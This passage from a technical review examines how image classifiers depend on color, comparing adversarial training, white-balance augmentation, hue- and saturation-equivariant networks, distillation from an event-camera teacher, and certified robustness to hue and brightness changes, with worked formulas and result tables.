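Kihara and colleagues provide more recent evidence from hue-rotated images, which are closer to normal pictures than plain rectangles are. On these images, their adversarially trained ResNet-34 kept 74% of its accuracy, compared with 82% for the ordinary one.

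General weakness doesn't easily explain this difference. Kihara and colleagues also tested the networks on sketches of ImageNet objects. The adversarially trained network got 21.3% right and the ordinary one 23.7%, and each score was 32% of that network's accuracy on photographs. Relative to its accuracy on photographs, the adversarially trained network therefore did worse than the ordinary one only when the colors were wrong. However, its preference for shape may have helped it with sketches and hidden some general weakness.

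The two networks were also trained differently. The ordinary network trained for 120 passes through the data, with random patches erased and with RandAugment, which applies random image changes, including some to color. The adversarially trained network trained for only 50 passes and used neither. Training on varied colors usually reduces color sensitivity, so the lack of it in the adversarially trained network could explain part of the gap. Kihara and colleagues also trained each network only once.

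A third network suggests that these differences matter. Kihara and colleagues trained it on images with random noise, for 120 passes and with all the usual image changes. Like adversarial training, this made the network more resistant to fine-grained noise, which lowered its accuracy by 16 points, compared with 30 for the ordinary network. But its average accuracy over the hue rotations was 0.8 points higher than the ordinary network's. Learning to ignore fine noise therefore doesn't always increase color sensitivity. Either adversarial training has a further effect, perhaps because it suppresses fine patterns more strongly, or much of the difference arose because the adversarially trained network was trained without the color changes.

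### Separating color from the border

A better version of the border test would vary the border's color and the picture's average color independently. It would use four versions of each photograph, all with borders of the same width. The border would be either pure red, with luminance 0.299, or a gray of the same luminance.

| Border | Average color as with a plain gray border | Average color shifted toward red |
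|---|---|---|
| Gray | Picture unchanged | Picture tinted slightly red |
| Red | Picture tinted slightly away from red | Picture unchanged |

The size of the tint follows from the color coordinates in the proposed color-bias test, u = R − Y and v = B − Y. Both are 0 for the gray border, while the red border has u = 0.701 and v = −0.299. A border five pixels wide covers a fraction f = 0.087 of the image, so balancing its color requires a shift in the rest of the image of f/(1 − f), or about 0.096, times these values. Inside the red border, u is lowered by 0.067 and v is raised by 0.029. Inside the gray border, the same shifts are made in the opposite direction. Luminance stays the same, except where a color falls outside the range a screen can display.

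The drop in accuracy when a gray border is added to the original photograph, with the picture itself unchanged, measures the effect of a border of that brightness. The difference between the left and right columns measures the effect of average color, and the difference between the gray and red rows measures the effect of a red border when the average stays fixed. The experimenter would repeat the test with other colors and compare networks that differ only in whether their training included adversarial examples. If the adversarially trained networks lose more accuracy than the others between the columns, they depend more on average color. If they lose more only when the gray border is added, the original result was mainly a border effect.

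## Networks and training methods that reduce dependence on color

Training against small pixel changes does not protect a network from recoloring, so researchers have developed methods that target color. Some vary the colors of the training images, some design the network to account for hue changes, and others train the network with a teacher network that receives images without color. Each method may discard color information that a classifier needs.

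### Camera errors as training data

Color jitter and channel swaps made Singh and colleagues' networks more accurate on recolored images, but white-balance errors in cameras change colors in a different way. A camera sets its white balance by multiplying the red, green and blue readings by factors meant to make white objects look white under the current light. Wrong factors tint the whole picture. If the red factor is 20% too high and the blue factor 20% too low, a gray wall at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), a dull orange. A hue rotation can't reproduce this tint because it leaves gray unchanged. The camera processes colors further after setting the white balance, so one wrong setting can shift different colors by different amounts.

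Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, found that tints caused by wrong white-balance settings harm both networks that classify images and networks that label every pixel. They tried recoloring the training images to simulate these errors and, separately, running an existing correction algorithm on the training and test images before the network receives them. Both methods improved results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene collection ADE20K. Simulating the errors is fast enough for routine use, taking about one second on a graphics processor to make ten versions of a 12-megapixel photograph.

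To correct the tint of a test image, an algorithm has to estimate the color of the light from the picture alone. The estimate can be wrong, because a red wall in white light can look like a white wall in red light, and a wrong estimate would remove color that helps to identify the object. Training on simulated color errors avoids this risk because it leaves the test image unchanged, but it prepares the network only for the tints that were simulated. Neither method forces the network to ignore hue altogether.

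### Filters in several colors

Varied training images teach a network to tolerate color changes, but it has to learn each shape in enough colors. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, instead design the network so that what it learns about a shape in one color carries over to others. They want each layer Φ to satisfy

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

where T rotates the hue of the image x and T′ rearranges the layer's output in a known way. This property is hue equivariance. If T′ changes nothing, the layer is hue-invariant. Ordinary convolution already has the same property for position: when an object moves to the right, its pattern in the feature map moves too.

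The method works as follows:

1. Choose n evenly spaced hue rotations. For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues use three: 0, 120 and 240 degrees. These form a group, which means that any two in a row equal another one in the set and each has an inverse.
2. In the first layer, make n copies of every filter. Treat the three weights at each position as a color, and rotate that color by a different angle in each copy.
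3. Apply all the copies to the image, which gives n versions of each feature map.
4. In later layers, give each filter weights for all n versions, and make its copies by shifting those weights around in a cycle.
5. Before the final classification, take the maximum over the n versions, a step called pooling.

Rotating a color by θ means turning it around the line from black to white in RGB space. With c = cos θ, a = (1 − c)/3 and b = sin θ/√3, the new components are

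R′ = (c + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B

G′ = (a + b)R + (c + a)G + (a − b)B

B′ = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (c + a)B

For 120 and 60 degrees, the coefficients form these matrices:

```
            0   0   1                   2/3  -1/3   2/3
H(120°) =   1   0   0        H(60°) =   2/3   2/3  -1/3
            0   1   0                  -1/3   2/3   2/3
```

The first matrix is simply a channel swap.

A one-pixel filter with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) responds to red, and its rotated copies respond to green and blue.

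| Pixel | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Recoloring the pixel moves the 1 to another column, so the three outputs together still identify the color, but their maximum does not. Robustness to recoloring depends on this pooling step. When Lengyel and colleagues removed it, the network responded to hue shifts just like an ordinary one.

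Pooling doesn't remove all color information. A network with three rotations can't distinguish an entirely red picture from the same picture in green or blue, but it can still distinguish red from yellow, which is only 60 degrees away in hue. It can also use color contrasts, such as a red center against green leaves, if the contrast lies within the area that its filters cover before pooling.

### The edge of the RGB cube

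The possible RGB colors fill a cube, and most rotations push some colors out of it. The 60-degree rotation turns pure red into (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). Screens can't display a negative amount of blue, so software has to bring the color back into the cube. Setting blue to 0 gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), a dark yellow. The filter copies don't include this correction, so equivariance holds only approximately.

Lengyel and colleagues tested the effect of bringing rotated colors back into the RGB cube, using photographs of flowers and networks with two to ten hue rotations. Accuracy peaked at the angles built into each network, but the peaks differed in height. The peaks became equal when the researchers rotated the hues of the test images without bringing the colors back into the cube. Rotations by 120 and 240 degrees never move colors outside the cube, so a network with three rotations avoids the problem at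 its own angles.

They describe the matrix as equivalent to a hue shift in HSV, but the two agree exactly only at multiples of 120 degrees. An HSV shift of 60 degrees turns pure red into (1, 1, 0), which is much brighter than the matrix result. The matrix preserves the sum of the three channels, while the HSV shift preserves the largest and smallest channel values.

Standard preprocessing can also break equivariance. It usually subtracts a different mean from each channel and divides by a different standard deviation, after which a hue shift is no longer a rotation around the gray line. Lengyel and colleagues use the same mean and standard deviation for all three channels and report no loss of accuracy.

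### Results on digits and photographs

Equivariance helps most when a network has to recognize rare combinations of shape and color. Lengyel and colleagues trained small networks on 1,514 colored digits in 30 classes, one for each combination of ten digits and three colors, with some classes much rarer than others. The equivariant network without pooling scored 91.4% on a balanced test set, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network with about as many parameters. A pooled version scored 29.4%, and an ordinary network with grayscale input scored 24.2%. A network that identified every digit correctly but guessed its color would score about 33%.

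The experiments on photographs compared ordinary ResNets with pooled equivariant ones. In some versions, only the first two stages (groups of layers) are equivariant, and pooling comes right after them. The table gives percent accuracy on the original images and average accuracy over hue shifts around the whole color wheel.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
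| Ordinary | 66.8 / 13.4 | 69.9 / 37.6 | 71.3 / 47.0 | 69.7 / 54.7 |
| Fully equivariant | 68.2 / 33.3 | 70.2 / 54.0 | 71.4 / 59.0 | 66.9 / 56.9 |
| Two equivariant stages | 68.4 / 33.3 | 70.3 / 51.1 | 72.2 / 62.1 | 70.0 / 62.3 |
| Ordinary, color jitter | 68.8 / 68.4 | 72.7 / 72.3 | 69.2 / 69.1 | 69.4 / 67.1 |
| Fully equivariant, color jitter | 74.2 / 73.9 | 73.3 / 72.9 | 71.1 / 71.1 | 65.6 / 64.5 |
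| Two equivariant stages, color jitter | 71.7 / 71.4 | 72.8 / 72.6 | 71.4 / 71.3 | 69.4 / 68.7 |

Color jitter alone made the ordinary network more robust to hue shifts than equivariance alone did. With three rotations, the equivariant network did well at hue shifts of 0, 120 and 240 degrees but much worse in between. Slight jitter is enough to fill these gaps because they are narrow. Combining equivariance with jitter gave the best flower accuracy in the table.

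Full equivariance lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on ordinary ImageNet images and by 1.5 points on Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Lengyel and colleagues kept the number of parameters about equal, so they had to reduce the equivariant network's width from 64 channels to 55. The network also needed nearly three times as many multiplications. Limiting equivariance to two stages avoided the drop in ImageNet accuracy.

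They suggest that this limited version lets later layers learn features for particular colors. But these features can't distinguish red from green or blue, because the earlier pooling has already removed that difference.

### Saturation and lightness on a circle

Hue suits this method because it is circular, whereas saturation and brightness have minimum and maximum values. For example, raising a saturation of 0.9 by 0.3 stops at 1, so lowering it again by 0.3 gives 0.7. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* extended equivariance to saturation and brightness by treating changes in them as ordinary shifts, so its equivariance to them is only approximate.

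Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, remove the ends by wrapping each scale around a circle. They work in HSL, a color description whose third number is lightness, the average of the largest and smallest RGB components. (They call it luminance, but pure yellow and pure blue have the same HSL lightness.) On a scale from 0 to 1, their formula for saturation amounts to

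s = 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ

Every saturation between the minimum and maximum corresponds to two angles, so mathematicians call the mapping a double cover. The three circles for hue, saturation and lightness form the hypertorus in the paper's title.

A pixel with saturation 0.9, for example, has an angle θ of about 53 degrees. A network with four saturation steps adds 90 degrees at a time, which gives copies with saturations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Shifting all four by another 90 degrees gives 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the same copies in a new order, and no values have to be cut off. When Yang and colleagues shifted an image's saturation down by 0.75 and back up, the average error was 8.65 steps on the 0 to 255 scale with the earlier method and practically zero with theirs.

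"Perfect" applies to steps around the circle, which differ from fading a picture. A 90-degree step raises a saturation of 0.5 to 1 but lowers one of 0.9 to 0.8. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the construction helps with real color changes.

The new construction treats hue the same way as the earlier method, so the experiment on hue-shifted digits tests the effect of the number of rotations, not of the construction. Yang and colleagues trained on digits with hues between 0 and 120 degrees and tested on the rest of the color wheel. As they added rotations, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 98.0% at four rotations, then fell to 90.8% at 20. To keep the networks the same size, they had cut the channels in the last feature map from 20 to 6.

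Camelyon17 is a better test. Its images of lymph-node tissue come from five hospitals, and their colors vary by hospital because each one prepares and scans its samples differently. The networks trained on images from three of the hospitals and had to classify images from another.

| Network | Error on the new hospital (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 28.9 |
| Lengyel and colleagues' network | 28.8 |
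| Hue only, four steps | 27.5 |
| Saturation only, earlier method, three steps | 16.1 |
| Saturation only, circle, four steps | 12.1 |
| Lightness only, circle, four steps | 21.9 |
| Hue and saturation, circle | 21.0 |
| Hue, saturation and lightness, circle | 20.0 |

Most of the gain came from handling saturation, and Yang and colleagues found that the distribution of saturation varies between the hospitals. The circle gave a further gain of about 4 points, but each network's standard deviation over five training runs was above 2 points, and the two networks also use different numbers of steps. Adding hue to saturation raised the error by 9 points. Yang and colleagues attribute such increases to having fewer filters. The loss of hue information might also contribute, although equivariance to hue alone did no harm.

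On unaltered images, the network with four saturation steps made more errors than a standard ResNet on five of six datasets, with gaps ranging from 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.0 on Pets. It made fewer errors only on Stanford Cars. According to a caption in the paper, the method outperforms the baselines on unaltered images, but the paper's results don't support this for saturation. When the researchers lowered the saturation of the test images by 0.5, the best of five versions beat every alternative on five of the six datasets. On Caltech-101, AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, had a lower error rate, 35.5% compared with 40.0%.

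When hue, saturation and lightness were combined, with four steps for each, training used about 32 times as much memory as the version without extra copies and ran at a twelfth of the speed.

### A teacher that sees no color

The network can also learn from a teacher network trained without color. Kihara and colleagues use a ResNet-34 that other researchers had trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. Each pixel of an event camera responds only to changes in brightness, so the recordings mostly trace edges. The teacher classifies only 48.4% of its test recordings correctly.

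The student is an ordinary ResNet-34 that receives color photographs. For every training photograph, it tries to give the correct label and also to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all 1,000 classes for the event recording of the same picture. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE + α · T² · KL

CE measures the error on the correct label, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature T, set to 3, spreads both sets of probabilities more evenly over the classes. The main student uses α = 0.2, and another uses α = 1, so it learns only from the teacher.

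The table gives percent accuracy for the nine networks in the main comparison. The hue column averages accuracy over nine rotations and leaves out the unrotated images. A dash means that Kihara and colleagues plot the network's results but don't give an average.

| ResNet-34 | Natural colors | Grayscale | Hue rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
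| Event teacher only | 53.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Color teacher and labels | 74.7 | 63.0 | – |
| Grayscale teacher and labels | 74.6 | 69.5 | – |
| Black-and-white teacher and labels | 64.8 | 56.2 | – |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| Training with random noise | 74.4 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 72.2 | 62.5 | 61.2 |

The student that learned only from the event teacher depends very little on color. It kept 98% of its accuracy on grayscale images and under an average hue rotation, and few channels in its early layers responded differently when the hue changed. But it lost 20 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, mostly because its teacher is a weak classifier.

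The main student scored 4.2 points lower than the ordinary network on ordinary photographs and about 4.5 points higher on hue-rotated ones. On a mix of the two, it would make fewer errors than the ordinary network only if at least about half the photographs were hue-rotated. When both networks were trained longer and on more varied images, the drop was 5.1 points and the gain 1.8, raising that share to about three quarters. The drop on ordinary photographs also varies by architecture, from 3.1 points for ConvNeXt to 13.1 for VGG16.

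Event data aren't necessary for this effect. The student with the grayscale teacher was about 5 points more accurate than the main event student on both natural and gray images. In the hue plots, Kihara and colleagues find it more robust than the ordinary network but no more robust than the event student. Another student, whose teacher had trained on edge drawings made from ordinary photographs, scored 71.2% in natural colors and 65.5% on rotated hues, slightly better than the event student on both. Kihara and colleagues argue that only the event teacher improved color robustness, shape use, resistance to fine noise and transfer to new tasks all at once, not that color invariance requires event data.

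The network trained on stylized images favors shape about as strongly as the event students do on the style-transfer images, but it loses nearly as much accuracy as the ordinary network when hues rotate. Learning to use shape therefore doesn't automatically make a network insensitive to color.

### Attacks during training, and guarantees

Hosseini and Poovendran's network, trained with random color shifts, had 69.1% accuracy under their hue-shift attack. Adversarial training goes further by searching for harmful colors during training. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) combines changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with small pixel changes. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the strength of each change within its own allowed range.

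The attack also searches over the order of the changes, because order affects the result. Multiplying a pixel value of 0.5 by 1.2 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.7, while adding first gives 0.72. Hsiung and colleagues report that networks trained on these combinations withstand them much better than networks trained only against pixel changes. As with ReColorAdv, the protection depends on how thoroughly the attack searches during training, and this training can lower accuracy on unaltered images.

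Failed attacks can't prove that a classifier is safe, because an untried hue might still fool it. A certificate proves that no change within a stated range alters the classifier's answer for a given image. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020) adds a layer in front of the network that takes the size of the color change as input and outputs the recolored image. Existing verification tools can then bound the network's scores over a range of hue, saturation or lightness changes. These bounds become too loose over a wide range, so the method divides the range into smaller pieces.

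A simplified case shows why dividing the hue range helps. Suppose the correct class leads by more than 2 points at some hue, and the lead can change by at most 0.5 points per degree. The network's answer then stays correct for 4 degrees on either side. If the same holds at 45 hues spaced 8 degrees apart, the answer is correct around the whole color wheel. For a large network, it is hard to prove a useful limit on how fast the lead can change.

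Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, use randomized smoothing, which avoids calculating such limits inside the network. The classifier votes on many randomly altered copies of an image, and the most common answer wins. For a brightness shift drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner stays the same for any added shift smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the winner's share of the votes, above one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.26. The vote share is an estimate from a limited number of copies, so in practice the certificate holds with high probability. It also requires that two changes in a row equal one larger change, which fails if software cuts off values at 0 or 1.

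A classifier that averages its scores over every possible HSV hue rotation of an image is guaranteed to give the same output for any rotation of that image's hue. Rotating the image first only changes the order in which the same versions appear, so the average stays the same. But the classifier also can't use hue to tell a ripe banana from a green one.

### What full invariance costs

Whether losing color information through pooling matters depends on how reliably color indicates the class. Lengyel and colleagues tested this on digits, varying how widely the hues were scattered around a typical hue for each class. With little scatter, the equivariant network without pooling did better than the invariant network with pooling. Once the standard deviation of the hues reached 48 degrees, the invariant network did better because color had become mostly noise. The equivariant network did better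 than an ordinary network at every setting.

Networks can classify many everyday photographs about as well without color. Yang and colleagues list a grayscale version of ResNet whose error was within about 1.1 percentage points of the color version's on all six datasets. On Pets, it classified 69.6% of images correctly, compared with 68.5% in color. Singh and colleagues' color-trained network lost 21 points on the same dataset when tested in gray. If Yang and colleagues trained their network in gray, as its low error implies, nearly all of that loss came from the mismatch between training and test images rather than from the lack of color.

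Color invariance should reduce accuracy most on images of flowers, birds and tissue, but the evidence is mixed. Changes in hue barely affected the fully equivariant flower network trained with color jitter, yet it was 7 points more accurate than the ordinary network on natural colors. Lengyel and colleagues attribute the gain to the color information that the network retains. However, a network whose first layer was built to be insensitive to changes in color and lighting did slightly better, at 75.1%, so the gain may have another cause. Without jitter, the same layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.3% to 38.8%. Yang and colleagues' grayscale network lost no accuracy on that dataset, so the layer must have removed something other than color, perhaps fine detail needed to classify such small images.

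Singh and colleagues' training with channel swaps caused the clearest loss for birds, lowering accuracy in natural colors by 6 points. Kihara and colleagues' transfer tests also suggest that reducing dependence on color can reduce accuracy. They froze the event-trained student and trained only a new final layer on each of 19 datasets. Compared with the ordinary network, the student did best on small everyday pictures, chest X-rays and handwritten digits, the last two of which contain no color. It did worst on satellite images, birds, lymph-node tissue, pets and food. Color can matter in all five, but so can fine texture, which the student also learned to ignore.

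For tissue images, the useful kind of invariance depends on the source of the color differences. A hospital's staining and scanning can change saturation without changing the diagnosis, which is why saturation equivariance helped on Camelyon17. In skin lesions, color can be part of the diagnosis. An equivariant network can keep that information for its final layer only if it classifies without pooling, but Lengyel and colleagues found that without pooling it is no more robust to hue shifts than an ordinary network.
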